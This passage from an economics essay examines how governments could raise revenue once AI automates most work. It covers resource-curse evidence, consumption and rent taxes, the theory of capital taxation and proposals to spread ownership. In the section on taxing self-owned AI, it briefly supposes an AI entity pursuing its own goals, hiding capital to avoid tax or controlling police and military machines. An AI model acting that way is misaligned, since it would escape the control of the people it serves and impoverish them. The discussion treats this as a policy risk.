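Nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed neighbourhoods still paid nothing, so losing money is unlikely to be the only reason people took part. *Building State and Citizen* (Weigel, 2017), an earlier version of the study, argues that visits from tax collectors showed people that the state was capable, which made it seem worth influencing. If this is right, people might still pay attention to a government funded by AI revenue, since it could show its competence in other ways.

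Experiments in Uganda point to a different explanation. Martin used laboratory games in which people could give up some of their own money to punish a leader. Taxing their earnings first made them 12% more willing to do so, and 30% more willing in the group with the most experience of paying taxes. The games were part of a study of 371 Kampala residents, according to *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. Martin attributes the result to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing money more than failing to gain it. When a leader steals, taxpayers lose money they had earned, while people who never paid tax only miss out on a benefit.

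De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues broadened this into a theory about ownership. They ran games in Uganda and Ghana and an experiment with a nationally representative sample of Ugandans, and found that people demand more from government when they feel public money is theirs. Paler's results fit the theory. The tax group was 4 points more likely to say the district's money belonged to citizens, but was no angrier with the government.

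If a sense of ownership is what matters, taxing people's work is only one way to create it. A sales tax hidden in shop prices might create less of it, because people may not notice they are paying. A government funded by AI revenue could tell citizens that the money was theirs and publish how it spent all of it. Paler's experiment suggests that publishing the spending would help, but a government that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have little reason to do so.

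These effects are modest, and the experiments measure only what people ask for, not whether governments respond. Paler's taxpayers felt no more powerful than anyone else, and they were right, since they could not threaten the district's revenue. In Kananga, however, so many people refused to pay that the province had a practical reason to win them over. A feeling of ownership would not give people that leverage.

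### From oil to AI

Oil money goes straight to the government in a rentier state, whereas the profits from AI would go first to companies. This difference matters because oil had no clear effect on democracy when companies kept most of the profits. An automated country would most resemble an oil state if its government taxed AI heavily or owned it. Heavy taxes on AI profits are also an obvious way to replace lost wages, but they could further weaken citizens' bargaining power with the government.

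Leaving the profits with the companies would not be safe either. The old oil companies were foreign and took most of their profits abroad, but a domestic AI company could use its profits to influence its own government, which is the danger Carvalho describes.

Oil fields also cannot move. A government that controls one can raise its share of the profits to 98% and the oil will still be there. A data centre is hard to move once built, but its owner can build the next one in another country and copy its models there in hours. Some governments could therefore lose tax revenue from work without collecting much from AI. They would then depend as little on workers as oil states do, but without the oil revenue.

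Holmes's August 2026 column *The AI curse* points out that data centres need land, water, electricity and local permission, which gives citizens something to withhold. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area. Holmes doubts that this leverage will last, because a determined government can take land by compulsory purchase, override local planning rules or claim emergency powers over the electricity grid.

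Rulers of oil states have always needed people. Andrew Ng notes in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* that the ruler of an oil-rich country can hire foreign contractors to extract the oil and use the proceeds to pay security forces. But the ruler still depends on the contractors to turn up and the guards to obey. Iran's shah spent much of the country's oil wealth on the military, but oil workers went on strike in 1978, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the government fell. Transformative AI could run the oil fields and perhaps do the guards' work too, so in this respect the danger is probably greater than it has been in oil states.

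The most hopeful evidence comes from countries that had strong institutions before they had oil. Ross notes that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Van der Ploeg's (2011) survey of the economic research, *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as resource-rich economies that did well while many others did badly. Norway was a settled democracy long before it found oil, and its voters could decide what to do with the money, much of which went into a public fund.

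But Norway never stopped needing its taxpayers. Its fuel exports were worth about 13% of GDP in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait, and most Norwegians still worked and paid tax in the rest of the economy. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can receive a windfall on top of a working tax system without harm. It doesn't show what happens when the windfall replaces that system, and no large democracy has ever gone through such a change.

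## Can taxes on consumption and rents replace taxes on work?

Economists have begun to calculate how governments could replace taxes on work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, first consider a stage of automation in which machines do most of the production but people still do nearly all of the consumption. For this stage, they recommend taxing consumer spending and economic rents, such as income from land.

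### The most that a wage tax can raise

When a government raises its tax on wages, it collects more from each hour of work, but people work fewer hours. Past a certain rate, total revenue falls. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most revenue a wage tax can raise.

Call the tax rate τ and the capital share α, so that the labour share is 1 − α. The elasticity of labour supply, ε, measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5%. The amount of work is then proportional to (1 − τ)^ε. Output falls by a smaller proportion than work does, because the machines are still there, and is proportional to (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)). Wages always make up the share 1 − α of output, so revenue is τ(1 − α) times output. It peaks at a tax rate of 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where the government collects this share of output:

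(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

The table shows the results when ε is 0.5.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 29% | 87% | 25% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

All levels of US government together collect about 25% of GDP in tax. If the labour share fell below about 29%, no wage tax could raise that much. Wage taxes would fall short well before then, since few voters would accept a rate of 87%. On the automated island, where the labour share was 20%, the government needed 425 coins, or 28% of output, to maintain its spending and compensate workers.

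These limits are shares of output, and output may be growing fast. The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that the US tax base is safe for this reason. It calculates that revenue would fall below the previous year's level only if the labour share dropped from 57% to about 52% in a single year, and that growth would make up the loss a year later.

But a richer population usually wants more from its government. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the European Union, where governments tax labour income at about 37%, but capital income and consumption at about 20%. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by 12%. If public services grow as fast as people's demand for them, by about 11%, the deficit widens by 0.87% of output. Nearly all of this comes from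 income moving from workers to capital owners, who pay a lower rate. If governments keep services at their old level instead, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of output.

So growth can pay for the services people have now, but not for all the services they would want once they were richer. Governments could also close the gap by letting pensions and other cash benefits rise only with prices or wages, but the recipients would then fall behind everyone else. The model assumes that everyone who loses a job finds another, so it leaves out the cost of supporting people who don't.

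### What a consumption tax falls on

Suppose a woman has $100,000 in savings and will earn $300,000 over the rest of her career, counting future wages at their value today. Without taxes, she can buy $400,000 worth of goods. If the government adds a 25% consumption tax, each dollar's worth of goods costs her $1.25, so she can buy $320,000 worth.

Now suppose the government replaces that tax with a 20% tax on her wages and a one-time 20% tax on her savings. She keeps $240,000 in wages and $80,000 in savings, so she can again buy $320,000 worth of goods. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in general, a constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at rate t/(1 + t).

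The two systems also give her the same incentive to work, since an hour that pays $10 buys $8 worth of goods under either one. Neither discourages saving. Under the consumption tax, $125 buys $100 worth of goods today. If she saves it for a year at 5% interest, she has $131.25, which buys $105 worth, so she still earns 5%. A 20% income tax that also covered interest would cut her return to 4%.

A new consumption tax is also a tax on existing wealth, so it is hard on people who live on savings. A retired man with $100,000 in the bank has already paid tax on the wages he saved. If the government replaces its wage tax with a 25% consumption tax, his savings buy only $80,000 worth of goods, and he has no wages to benefit from the tax cut. A 20-year-old with no savings loses nothing from the switch. Korinek and Lockwood set aside an explicit tax on existing wealth, partly because people could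 object that it was expropriation. A new consumption tax has the same effect on the retired man, though he may not see it as expropriation.

The two systems also differ in who holds the wealth. A one-time tax brings in the money immediately, and the government has to invest it and spend it gradually. Under a consumption tax, private owners control all the capital until they spend it. The difference doesn't affect what anyone can buy, but it could greatly affect who has political influence.

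Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to raise all US tax revenue, because that revenue is about 25% of national income and consumption is about two thirds. By Bastani and colleagues' measure, consumption tax rates in EU countries range from about 16% to 29%. The US rate would have to be higher if automation diverted output from consumption into building machines, reaching 50% if people consumed only half of national income.

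### How a flat tax can favour the poor

People with low incomes spend nearly everything they get, while the rich save a lot. A flat tax on spending therefore takes a larger share of a poor household's income. Sending everyone an equal payment can reverse this.

A 25% consumption tax costs a household that earns $25,000 and saves nothing $5,000, or 20% of its income. It costs a household that earns $400,000 and saves $150,000 $50,000, or 12.5% of its income. If the government then sends each household $10,000 a year, the poorer one spends the payment and the richer one saves it.

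| | Poorer household | Richer household |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $25,000 | $400,000 |
| Equal payment | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Savings | $0 | $160,000 |
| Spending, including tax | $35,000 | $250,000 |
| Tax | $7,000 | $50,000 |
| Payment minus tax | +$3,000 | −$40,000 |
| As a share of income | +12% | −10% |

Any household that spends less than $50,000 a year gains overall, and the government has $37,000 left from these two for other purposes.

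In *Raising Revenue with a Progressive Value-Added Tax*, Gale (2020) proposes something similar for the United States, with a 10% tax and a basic income worth 20% of the poverty line. A family would pay more than it received only if it spent over twice the poverty line. The Tax Policy Center estimates that the plan would raise after-tax income by almost 17% for the poorest fifth of households. Gale would also adjust means-tested benefits for the rise in prices.

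A value-added tax (VAT) is a consumption tax that each firm in a supply chain pays part of. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a baker for $40 and the baker sells the bread for $100. With a VAT of 10%, the farmer charges $44 and sends $4 to the government. The baker charges $110 and owes $10, but subtracts the $4 included in the price of the wheat and pays $6. The baker can subtract the tax on a new oven or a robot in the same way, so the tax does not discourage firms from investing. A tax on AI services could work like this if households paid it and firms got it back.

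*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) objects that a consumption tax reduces the value of the basic income it funds. The poorer household in the table returns $2,000 of its $10,000 in tax when it spends the money. The paper finds that taxing capital directly and paying out the proceeds would reduce inequality more.

A high enough rate could overcome this. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without wages, where the government pays out all the revenue equally, a 25% tax leaves each person consuming 80% of what their own wealth would pay for without the tax, plus 20% of the national average. The shares are 50% and 50% with a 100% tax, and 10% and 90% with a 900% tax. At that rate everyone would consume nearly the same amount, and the tax would still not discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood don't expect any government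 to manage such rates.

Paying a consumption tax does not by itself give people bargaining power with the government. Someone who lives entirely on a $10,000 government payment returns only $2,000 in tax, so the government would be $8,000 better off if that person left the country. People have fiscal leverage only if they pay more in tax than they receive from the government, and in a highly automated economy most of those people would be owners of capital.

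### What limits the rate

The easiest way to avoid a consumption tax is to sell things without reporting the sales. A VAT makes this harder, because the baker needs the farmer's invoice to claim the $4 back. A sales tax that only shops collect has no such check, and the Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, rejects the "Fair Tax", a proposed national sales tax, partly because it would be hard to enforce. A VAT still has gaps. Gale would exempt businesses with revenue below $200,000. Many countries also exempt particular goods or tax them at a lower rate, which reduces revenue and complicates the tax, as Democracy Journal's *The Taxman Cometh* points out.

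People can also legally avoid the tax by doing things for themselves. A tax on everything in the shops makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing up by hand untaxed, so some people will waste time washing up by hand. The same is true of cooking, childcare and repairs, and people without jobs would have more time for all of them. Korinek and Lockwood suggest higher taxes on goods that people use in time-consuming activities or alongside things the government cannot tax. The mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out the principles of such taxes in 1927.

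Most economists think rich countries gain little from this kind of fine-tuning today. Because taxes discourage work, governments keep rates low enough that the smaller distortions hardly matter. If few people worked, governments could set much higher rates, but the cost of a distortion tends to rise with the square of the tax rate. Doubling a rate from 20% to 40% would make the economic loss from leaving some activities untaxed about four times as large.

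Very rich people pose a different problem because they consume so little of what they own. An owner with $10 billion who earns 5% a year and spends $50 million, including tax, pays $10 million under a 25% consumption tax. That is 2% of a $500 million income. In theory, delaying spending doesn't reduce the present value of the tax. If $100 million stays invested for 30 years at 5%, it grows to $432 million, and spending it then brings the government $86 million. That is worth $20 million today, the same as the tax on spending the $100 million now. But this holds only if someone eventually spends the money in a country that still has the tax.

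In their shorter article for Brookings, Korinek and Lockwood mention a partial remedy, a tax on each person's income minus savings, with rates that rise with spending. This would take more from an owner who spends $50 million, but still nothing from one who reinvests everything. Trammell and Patel conclude that even with a flat consumption tax and equal payments, ownership of capital would become completely concentrated in the long run. People would have money to live on while a few owners controlled the machines. This is the most serious weakness of consumption taxes for anyone who cares about political power as well as income.

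Foreign owners may not pay the consumption tax at all. Bastani and colleagues consider a case in which investors from outside the EU finance all the new machines and spend their earnings in their own countries. If EU governments tax capital income according to where the owner lives, the deficit widens by 2.9% of output, even if those governments freeze public services. A country that imports its AI could therefore have a fast-growing economy and still be unable to raise enough revenue from its residents' spending.

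Korinek and Lockwood's results also assume that the rate never changes, and governments would be tempted to change it. People who have already saved cannot go back and spend the money at the old rate, so each unexpected increase is another tax on existing wealth. A government that promised not to do this again would face a commitment problem. If savers expected the rate to rise from 25% to 50% next year, the $125 that buys $100 worth of goods today would buy only $87.50 worth next year, even with 5% interest. They would rush to spend, and the tax would discourage saving after all. Trammell and Patel point out the opposite risk, that the rich would put off spending until taxes were low, which poorer people can't do.

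### Taxing rents

A tax on economic rent avoids many of these problems. Suppose the family on the island can let a field for 10 coins a year. If the government takes 6, the family still lets the field, because 4 coins are better than none. The monopoly ferry company likewise has no reason to change its fare. If its best fare earns 50 coins of rent and any other fare earns at most 45, a 60% tax leaves it with 20 coins at the best fare and at most 18 at any other.

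Korinek and Lockwood expect AI to create or enlarge several kinds of rent. Besides land, they list radio spectrum rights, satellite orbital slots, deposits of rare earths used in computer hardware, datasets that nobody can replicate and the profits of dominant AI companies. In their model, a government that cannot raise its consumption tax any further should tax such assets until the people who own more of them are no longer better off than everyone else.

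It is often hard to tell how much of an owner's income is rent. The price of a farm includes the value of its irrigation system, which someone had to build. The known deposits of a rare earth are fixed, but companies will search for more only if they can profit from what they find. A dataset that is impossible to copy now may have been expensive to collect.

High profits can also be a reward for risk. Imagine that investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail, and the tenth ends up worth $11 billion. The investors as a group have turned $10 billion into $11 billion, a return of 10%, even though the winner on its own looks like a monopolist earning enormous rents. If the government takes half of the winner's $10 billion profit, the investors get back only $6 billion, and next time they won't invest.

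A cash-flow tax solves this problem in theory. The government refunds half of every investment up front and later takes half of whatever it returns. Here the government and the investors would each put in $5 billion and receive $5.5 billion, so the investors would still earn 10%. The government in effect becomes a partner in every project, and it gains a lot only when returns are unusually high. But it also has to refund half of what was invested in the nine failures, and Korinek and Lockwood warn that this equal treatment of gains and losses is hard to put into practice. They suggest that an ordinary corporate tax could partly achieve the same result if companies could deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher rates on the most profitable companies, which would need international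 agreement.

Rents may also be too small. A land tax cannot raise more than the land earns, because owners would abandon land that was taxed more heavily. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of global income, and they see few signs of that share rising. If the US share is similar, even a 100% tax would raise only a fifth of what US governments collect now. The share is much higher if it includes urban land, but that land is valuable mainly because people want to be near one another, which they expect to matter less after automation. They think resources could eventually earn nearly all income, once solar panels and robot factories have filled the world, but that could take a long time.

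Monopoly profits from AI could be much larger, though nobody knows how large. Bastani and colleagues show that these profits help the budget only if the government taxes them more heavily than other capital income. If they grew by 5% of output and the government taxed them at 40% instead of 20%, it would collect an extra 1% of output. That would roughly cover the deficit in the paper's main scenario but would not replace the revenue from taxes on work.

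### Is the tax the hard part?

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) agrees with their paper that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes, but thinks the change will be easier than they suggest. Most rich countries already have a VAT. The United States does not, but it exempts many kinds of saving from income tax, so most American households already pay something like a progressive consumption tax. Weinzierl expects that if AI makes society very rich, fairly low rates will be enough and the distortions will hardly matter. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes a similar view among some tax specialists, who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment and think additional consumption taxes such as VAT could be enough.

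Whether low tax rates are enough depends on what the payments are for. A basic income that costs 15% of output today would cost 3% if the economy grew fivefold and the payment stayed the same. People living on it would be as comfortable as before but far poorer than the owners. If the payment kept pace with the economy, it would still cost 15% of output. Weinzierl is probably right that governments could prevent poverty with modest taxes, but sharing the gains from AI widely would take much higher taxes.

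Weinzierl worries more about people who lose their careers, and doubts that a basic income would do enough for them. He would consider using the revenue to subsidise work that people find meaningful. He also argues that taxes help make an economic system legitimate to the people who live under it, and that this can justify taxing the owners of capital even if they invest less as a result. Voters may not accept a consumption tax under which a billionaire pays 2% of a year's income, even if economists assure them that the billionaire will pay the rest later.

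## Should capital be taxed more heavily?

A consumption tax collects nothing from wealth until someone spends it, so an owner who reinvests everything can put off paying for decades. Governments can also tax capital directly, by taxing the income it produces, its value each year, or its transfer to heirs. A yearly tax on value works like a tax on income whose rate falls as returns rise. If machines earn 5% a year, a yearly tax of 1% of their value collects as much as a 20% tax on their income. If they earn 30%, the same 1% collects only as much as a tax of about 3% on their income.

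Economists mostly agree that taxing rents does little harm. They disagree about whether to tax the normal return as well.

### The case for leaving saving alone

Suppose someone saves $100 at 5% interest and the government takes 30% of the interest each year, leaving a return of 3.5%. The loss grows the longer the money stays invested.

| Years saved | Savings without the tax | Savings with the tax | Share lost |
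|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $163 | $141 | 13% |
| 40 | $704 | $396 | 44% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $3,119 | 76% |

The tax works like a sales tax whose rate rises the longer the buyer waits. Someone who spends each pay cheque at once never pays it. The rate rises faster when returns are higher. If AI raised returns to 30% a year, the same tax would leave a saver with 51% less after ten years than they would have had without it.

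Korinek and Lockwood trace much of today's advice on taxes to a 1976 theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz. If two nurses earn the same salary, and one spends it all while the other saves half for retirement, a tax on interest makes the saver pay more, although neither had more to begin with. If the government wants to redistribute from people who can earn more, it can tax high wages at higher rates. Atkinson and Stiglitz showed that a tax on interest then adds nothing useful and discourages saving. Their theorem assumes that there are wages to tax, that people at every level of earning ability are equally inclined to save, and that how much people work doesn't affect what they want to buy.

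In the mid-1980s, the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd concluded that the tax on capital should eventually fall to zero. In Judd's model, capitalists live on the returns from their savings, workers spend everything they earn, and the government taxes the capitalists and gives the money to the workers. Judd found that the tax should eventually disappear even if the government cares only about workers.

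Suppose that in the long run, owners build machines until the last one earns 5% a year after tax. Their return is then 5% whatever the tax rate, and workers get everything else the economy produces, as wages or transfers. A machine that adds 6% of its cost to output each year therefore leaves 1% of that cost for workers. If the government takes more than a sixth of what the machine earns, nobody builds it, and workers lose that 1%.

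### How the zero-tax result came undone

Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, proved that this result, which economists had treated as a benchmark for three decades, doesn't follow even from Chamley's and Judd's own models. People who used the result assumed that the economy would settle into a steady state and asked what the tax would be there, but the best policy may never lead to a steady state.

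Much depends on how savers respond to a tax they expect. A woman who wants $50,000 for her old age might save more to make up for the tax on her returns, or she might decide that saving is no longer worth it and spend the money now. The intertemporal elasticity of substitution measures how readily people shift their spending between years when the return changes. When it is below one, people who expect lower returns save more.

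In that case, a government that wants to help workers in Judd's model should announce a tax that rises over time. Capitalists save more in advance, and the extra machines raise both wages and tax revenue for many years. The tax never returns to zero. If the government has no other spending to finance and gives no weight to capitalists' welfare, its tax on wealth rises towards 100%. When the elasticity is above one, the tax falls to zero, but Straub and Werning find that it may take centuries to drop below 1%.

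Chamley's model has a single kind of household, a government that can borrow, and an upper limit on the capital tax rate. Straub and Werning show that if the elasticity is below one and the government starts with enough debt, it should keep the capital tax at the limit forever. It could still pay its bills if it lowered the tax at some point, but it would have to tax work more heavily.

Korinek and Lockwood describe an elasticity below one as the empirically most relevant case. But a tax approaching 100% should not be treated as advice, because the policy requires a government that can bind its successors to a schedule for generations, and it ends by running the capital stock down as far as it will go. Straub and Werning also take no position on which model of saving is right. Like them, Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, argues that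 Judd's result depends on an unstated assumption about how saving responds to tax, and that an equally plausible assumption gives a positive and possibly large rate. Economists can therefore no longer rely on a famous argument against taxing capital, but they still have no reliable figure for what the rate should be.

Korinek and Lockwood also note that the tax theorists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez recommend taxing capital income without exempting the normal return. One practical reason is that few people plan for their own old age as carefully as these models assume, let alone for their descendants in a hundred years. People who can earn more also tend to save a larger part of their income, contrary to one of Atkinson and Stiglitz's assumptions, so a tax on saving helps the government collect more from them. Another reason is that business owners can often present their pay as profit.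 When Finland introduced a lower tax rate for capital income in 1993, many self-employed people moved income into that category.

Automation would weaken some of these reasons for taxing capital. If there are hardly any wages, governments don't need to stop people disguising them as profit, and differences in earning ability matter little. But automation would do more to weaken the classical case against taxing capital. Atkinson and Stiglitz could recommend leaving interest untaxed because the government could redistribute better by taxing wages, and automation would leave few wages to tax.

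### What is left when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood argue that a tax on consumption would still be better. They prove that the government can abolish any tax on the normal return, raise the consumption tax to replace the revenue, and adjust the wage tax so that an hour's work buys as much as before. People then no longer have a reason to spend too early, and the gains can leave everyone better off. The higher consumption tax would still fall partly on existing wealth.

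The result changes if something such as evasion limits the consumption tax. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without wages, the government should then raise the consumption tax to its limit and tax capital income as well. Without a tax on capital income, savers have already balanced spending now against spending later, so a small tax that shifts this balance slightly does very little harm. The harm rises roughly with the square of the rate, so a 1% tax does about a hundredth of the harm of a 10% tax but raises about a tenth as much revenue. When wealth is unequal, some tax on capital income is therefore always worthwhile, and the best rate depends on how strongly savers respond.

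Korinek and Lockwood find that the rate should be higher still if the tax authority cannot tell rents from normal returns, especially when a few people own most of the assets that earn rents. A single tax on both discourages some investment, but part of it falls on land or monopoly profit, where it does no harm.

According to Growiec and colleagues, Bastani and Waldenström concluded in 2024 that even limited automation should make taxes on capital more important relative to taxes on labour, because capital's share of income would rise. Bastani and Waldenström also suggested that it may make sense to tax the kinds of capital that raise the pay of high earners. Straub and Werning mention an earlier model, by Marco Bassetto and Jess Benhabib, which includes an economy where returns stay the same however much capital people accumulate, as they might under full automation. With an elasticity below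 one, the median voter in that economy may want to tax capital forever.

### Would workers end up paying?

Albrecht thinks these taxes would hurt workers as long as there are workers. He separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how quickly returns fall as firms acquire more machines, which depends on how well machines replace people. The second is how much less people save when their after-tax return falls, and this determines who bears the tax. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, they fund fewer machines, and workers bear the loss through lower wages.

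Machines that easily replace people make this worse. Their returns change little as the number of machines rises or falls, so many machines have to disappear before owners earn their required return again.

The automated island shows how large the effect could be. Its government could compensate workers in full by raising the tax on owners from 12.5% to about 29% if owners kept all their machines. Suppose instead that owners insist on the same return after tax, all their income comes from machines that never wear out, and the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is one. Long-run output is then proportional to (1 − τ)^(α/(1 − α)), where τ is the tax rate and α is the capital share. Automation raises the exponent from two thirds to four.

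| Long-run result (coins) | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output, owners taxed at 12.5% | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Output, owners taxed at 29% | 869 | 644 |
| Wages, owners taxed at 12.5% | 600 | 300 |
| Wages, owners taxed at 29% | 521 | 129 |
| Revenue from owners at 12.5% | 50 | 150 |
| Revenue from owners at 29% | 101 | 150 |

Before automation, the higher tax brings in 51 more coins and lowers wages by 79. After automation, it brings in nothing extra and lowers wages by more than half. If saving did not respond to the tax, the government would collect the full 200 extra coins and wages would not change. The real outcome would fall between these extremes, because some of the island's income is rent, which cannot avoid the tax, and because owners would take years to run down their machines.

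Trammell and Patel would have all countries tax capital together, so that owners could not avoid the tax by moving it abroad. Albrecht replies that savers can escape even a worldwide tax by spending their money instead of investing it. He also sees a contradiction in their position, because it requires owners to build machines eagerly enough for capital to take over the economy but not to react much when governments tax those machines.

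The contradiction is weaker than Albrecht suggests. In the boom that Trammell and Patel expect, returns are far above what savers require. A machine that earns 60% of its price in a year and loses 30% of its value has a net return of 30%. A 50% tax on that return leaves 15%, while Albrecht's savers require only 3% to 5%. Owners would keep building, but they would have less to reinvest, so the economy would grow more slowly. Albrecht's argument is strongest near the point where accumulation stops, and it no longer applies if wages disappear, because the tax then has no wages to reduce. The remaining drawback is slower growth, which people living on transfers would have to weigh against larger payments today.

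His warning matters most during the long transition in between. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (2024) models this period from the workers' side, with a majority choosing a capital tax to fund a basic income. Workers prefer lower capital taxes during the transition and higher ones in the long run. Compared with a constant tax, this schedule benefits the owners of capital even more than it benefits the workers who chose it.

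The schedule also creates a commitment problem. Workers would have to accept low capital taxes while owners still needed their labour, and trust owners to pay high taxes later, when a strike would no longer cost owners much. A policy that maximises workers' income in the model could therefore be a bad deal for them in practice.

### Taxing AI that owns itself

Consumption taxes fail if the income from machines never reaches anyone who consumes it. Korinek and Lockwood describe several ways this could happen. A small group of people might own the AI industry, already consume all they want, and reinvest nearly everything. Or AI systems might control resources themselves and use them to acquire more. In both cases, a tax on capital would become the government's main way to raise revenue for the rest of the population.

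They treat the choice of tax rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest each year. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital and people live entirely on the tax it pays. Each year the entity spends some of its resources on its own goals, and the government cannot tax that spending. What remains is G times the capital the entity started with, so if G is 1.2, 100 units have become 120. The government takes a share τ of what remains for people to consume, and the entity reinvests the rest.

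If the entity starts with capital K, people consume τGK in the first year. The capital that remains is (1 − τ)GK, so each later year's consumption is (1 − τ)G times the last. After t years, people consume:

τ(1 − τ)^t × G^(t+1) × K

The government wants to make people as well off as possible over all future years. It counts next year's wellbeing at β times this year's, where β is slightly below one because people are impatient. Korinek and Lockwood assume logarithmic utility, which means that a 10% rise in consumption is worth the same to someone rich as to someone poor. Taking logarithms and adding up all the years, the part of total wellbeing that depends on the tax rate is:

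ln τ/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of a higher rate, which gives people more every year. The second is its cost, which is slower growth. The total is highest when 1/τ = β/((1 − β)(1 − τ)), which simplifies to:

τ = 1 − β

With the common estimate of 0.96 for β, the best rate is 4%. Under these assumptions, the rate does not depend on the growth factor G, so it is the same whether AI-driven growth is slow or fast. More patient people should choose a lower rate to let capital grow.

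This 4% tax applies to the whole capital stock, including capital left over from earlier years, so it amounts to a heavy tax on profit. If 100 units grow to 120, the government takes 4.8 units, or 24% of the 20 units of profit.

The best rate is much higher if people care more about having a steady income over time. For an intertemporal elasticity of σ, Korinek and Lockwood's general formula is τ = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ − 1). With σ at one half and G at 1.2, the best rate is about 11%, and the government takes nearly two thirds of the profit. People then consume more than two and a half times as much in the first year as they would at 4%. But capital grows by about 7% a year instead of 15%, so after about 14 years they consume less than they would have at the lower rate. They choose the higher rate because they expect to be rich later and want to consume more now.

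Faster growth widens the gap between the two cases. If AI capital doubled every year, the rate would still be 4% in the logarithmic case but about 31% in the other. The 4% figure is therefore a convenient benchmark rather than an estimate of the rate a government should set.

Existing corporate taxes could provide a legal starting point, since they already apply to entities that are not people. But they would need a different design, because their deductions largely exempt the normal return, which a harvesting tax is meant to collect.

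Enforcement is the model's weakest point. The entity owns every machine in the economy and cares nothing for human consumption, yet it pays the tax without hiding its capital or spending more on its own goals to avoid paying. It might well also control the machines that police and fight, and then nobody could collect from it. In Korinek and Lockwood's more practical alternative reading, a government or charity operates the AI for people's benefit. It should spend nothing on other goals, pay out 1 − β of its resources each year and reinvest the rest. This avoids taxing a powerful owner, but people would then depend on whoever ran the institution.

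### Changing who owns the machines

A government could tax capital heavily and pay everyone a good income without changing who owns the capital. In a September 2026 survey of proposed policies, Growiec and colleagues expect computers and robots to be the scarce input under full automation and to earn almost all income. They show that taxing that income at 50% and paying out the revenue equally would halve the gap between each person's income and the average, and that at 100% everyone would have the same income. These results assume a fixed capital stock and leave out the tax's effect on saving, so they don't show how much income there would be to divide.

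However, the owners would still own the capital, and Growiec and colleagues point out that they would have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than capital income.

Trammell and Patel object to concentrated ownership for this kind of reason. They argue that only redistributing capital itself will keep "real power" widely shared, and that sharing power is presumably the main reason to keep private property at all once machines do the work. If a few people are going to own everything, they write, the state might as well own it instead and divide the income equally. State ownership might do as well on income, but the government would need its citizens even less than an oil state does.

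To keep ownership spread out, the tax rate has to rise with wealth. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more and to earn higher returns, partly because fast-growing private companies accept money mainly from large investors. Suppose a large fortune grows by 25% a year while small savers' money grows by 15%. After 50 years, the ratio of the fortune to the small savings would be about 65 times what it was at the start. An extra annual tax of 8% on the fortune would keep the ratio constant. A flat tax on both would leave the ratio growing as before.

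Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital more heavily would do economic harm by reducing saving. In today's economy, lower saving eventually reduces the level of income, but long-run growth comes mainly from better technology. If machines could build more machines without people, lower saving would reduce the growth rate itself. For example, if capital earns 20% a year and its owners reinvest 90% of that, it grows 27-fold in 20 years. If a tax reduces the reinvested share to 70%, capital grows about 14-fold. They consider this slower growth worth accepting for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

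A tax on large inheritances might do less damage. People seem to care less about money they will leave behind than about money they will spend themselves. About half of what people leave is money they had not spent because they died earlier than they planned, so taxing it hardly affects how much they save. Trammell and Patel would also subsidise small inheritances, perhaps starting with a "baby bonus" for every child. This would give capital to people who would otherwise never have any, since nobody could save from wages.

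Inheritance taxes apply only when wealth passes to heirs, which will happen less often if people live much longer. Families can also place money in trusts that last for generations, and founders can leave their wealth to charitable foundations. US foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation earning 30% would still grow by about a quarter every year.

For this reason Trammell and Patel suggest extending minimum spending rules to rich individuals and raising the required spending rate. If the government confiscated whatever an owner failed to spend, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. The rule would be simple, and governments would not have to call it a tax, but it would limit how fast a fortune grows without limiting what the owner buys. An owner forced to spend billions a year could spend them on election campaigns or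 private guards, so the rule could increase the political influence it was meant to limit unless it excluded such purchases.

Trammell and Patel would also help small savers directly. Governments could let ordinary banks invest deposits more freely, or give fast-growing companies reasons to sell shares to the public earlier. These measures would narrow the gap in returns without taxing anyone, but they would not help people with no savings to invest.

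In the model of repression by Acemoglu and colleagues, heavy taxes give owners a reason to overthrow a democracy once they no longer need workers, which is a reason to spread ownership early. But Albrecht's warning about taxing machines applies in that early period, when machines still raise wages. Inheritance taxes look like the best place to start because they break up large fortunes and discourage relatively little of the saving that wages still depend on.

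## Can one country tax capital by itself?

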